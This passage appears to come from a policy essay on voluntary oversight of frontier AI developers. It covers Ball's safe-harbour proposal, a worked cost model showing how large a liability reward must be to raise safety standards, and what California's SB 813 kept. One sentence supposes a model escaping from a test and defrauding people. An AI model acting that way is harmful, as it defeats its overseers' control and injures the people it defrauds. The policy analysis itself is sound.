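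xAI's choice is informative because one might expect a developer to object most to the safety chapter. That chapter asks a lot in testing and documentation, but it lets companies define their own risk tiers, so it needn't stop a developer from releasing anything. xAI's signature shows that a company hostile to much of the code would accept its safety procedures. It says little about whether the company would accept a fixed limit on capability.

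### Oversight in exchange for protection

A government can offer developers a much larger reward than less paperwork. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who volunteer for outside oversight receive a safe harbour from liability. As in Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, the government would license private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that a user caused by misusing its model.

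A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that stopped meeting the standard. Victims could still sue over harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

Developers might choose the most lenient private body. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits, even those that had done nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency. The threat may be less convincing if one body certifies most of the industry, because revoking its licence would expose most developers to lawsuits at once.

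Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI with the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, because people use telephones for almost everything and the company can't be responsible for every use. He adds that without the safe harbour, judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, and that only about half of the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims.

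The comparison with phone companies is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a model may give an attacker a working exploit, whereas a phone company doesn't give a fraudster the skill to commit fraud. A developer can also reduce that risk by removing the capability or blocking its use, and one reason to do so is to avoid paying damages. A safe harbour from liability takes that reason away, so the standard for qualifying has to give developers another reason to reduce the risk.

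### How large the reward has to be

Whether such an exchange improves safety depends on both the standard and the reward. Suppose a developer can reduce a dangerous ability by *a* units at a cost of 0.5*a*² million dollars. It expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $10 million if it does nothing, and $2 million less for each unit of reduction. Without the exchange, its total cost is lowest at 2 units, where it spends $2 million on the reduction and expects to pay $6 million in damages, for a total of $8 million.

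Suppose the developer can join a scheme that requires a certain reduction and in return removes all or half of its remaining liability. It joins if doing so costs no more than $8 million.

| Reduction the standard requires | Cost of joining, full protection | Resulting reduction | Cost of joining, half protection | Resulting reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 million | 1 | $4.5 million | 1 |
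| 2 | $2 million | 2 | $5 million | 2 |
| 3 | $4.5 million | 3 | $6.5 million | 3 |
| 4 | $8 million | 4 | $9 million (declines) | 2 |
| 5 | $12.5 million (declines) | 2 | $12.5 million (declines) | 2 |

Full protection is just enough to make the developer accept a standard of 4, while half protection is not. A more demanding standard therefore needs a larger reward. Ball suggests weaker protection, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but he expects that some companies might then decline to join.

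A generous reward for a weak standard can do harm. At a standard of 2, the developer does what it would have done anyway and saves $6 million that its victims would otherwise have expected to receive. At a standard of 1, it cuts its safety work in half. Every developer would join in both cases, so the number that join is a poor measure of success.

A safe harbour is also worth no more to a developer than the liability it removes, which is small if victims are unlikely to win in court or the developer has few assets. A developer that expects to pay only $1 million in damages won't spend $5 million on safeguards, even for complete protection. Stronger liability law would make a safe harbour more attractive.

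### What California kept

California considered an exchange of this kind in Senate Bill 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an early version of the bill, under which the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would presume that the developer had exercised reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This was close to Ball's weaker version. The law firm Pillsbury suggested that certification could give developers legal protection and a better reputation.

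The presumption was gone from the bill's main provisions by January 2026, when the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed both the state's chamber of commerce and an association of plaintiffs' lawyers among the opponents. The trade group TechNet complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". That is a fair description, because the standard is voluntary and the presumption was the reward for meeting it.

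The standard also became weaker. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a June version would have created an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went substantially beyond the legal minimum. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September doesn't include it. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which a state agency designates qualified auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one, and if they do, the payment can't depend on the result.

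Only one clause of the legal protection remains. It makes the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer, because the victim's lawyers could use a report of problems that the developer then failed to fix.

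If an audit lowered the developer's expected liability by a tenth, meeting a standard of 2 in the example would save the developer $0.6 million before the auditor's fee. It would still reject a standard of 3. On those figures, the law would mostly attract developers that already met the standard, which is a better result than Responsible Care's but would add little safety.

Developers may also want an audit because customers and investors might ask for one. A related law, Assembly Bill 1405, should make audits more credible by requiring auditors to register and meet independence standards. According to Xinhua, OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

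Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward the deadline for the auditors' designation criteria to May 2027 and asked for expert advice on stronger measures, Mondaq reports. These included placing the auditors inside the leading AI companies and requiring a government-verified "kill switch". If developers think the state will adopt such measures unless voluntary audits work, they have a reason to hire an auditor beyond the small advantage it gives them in court.
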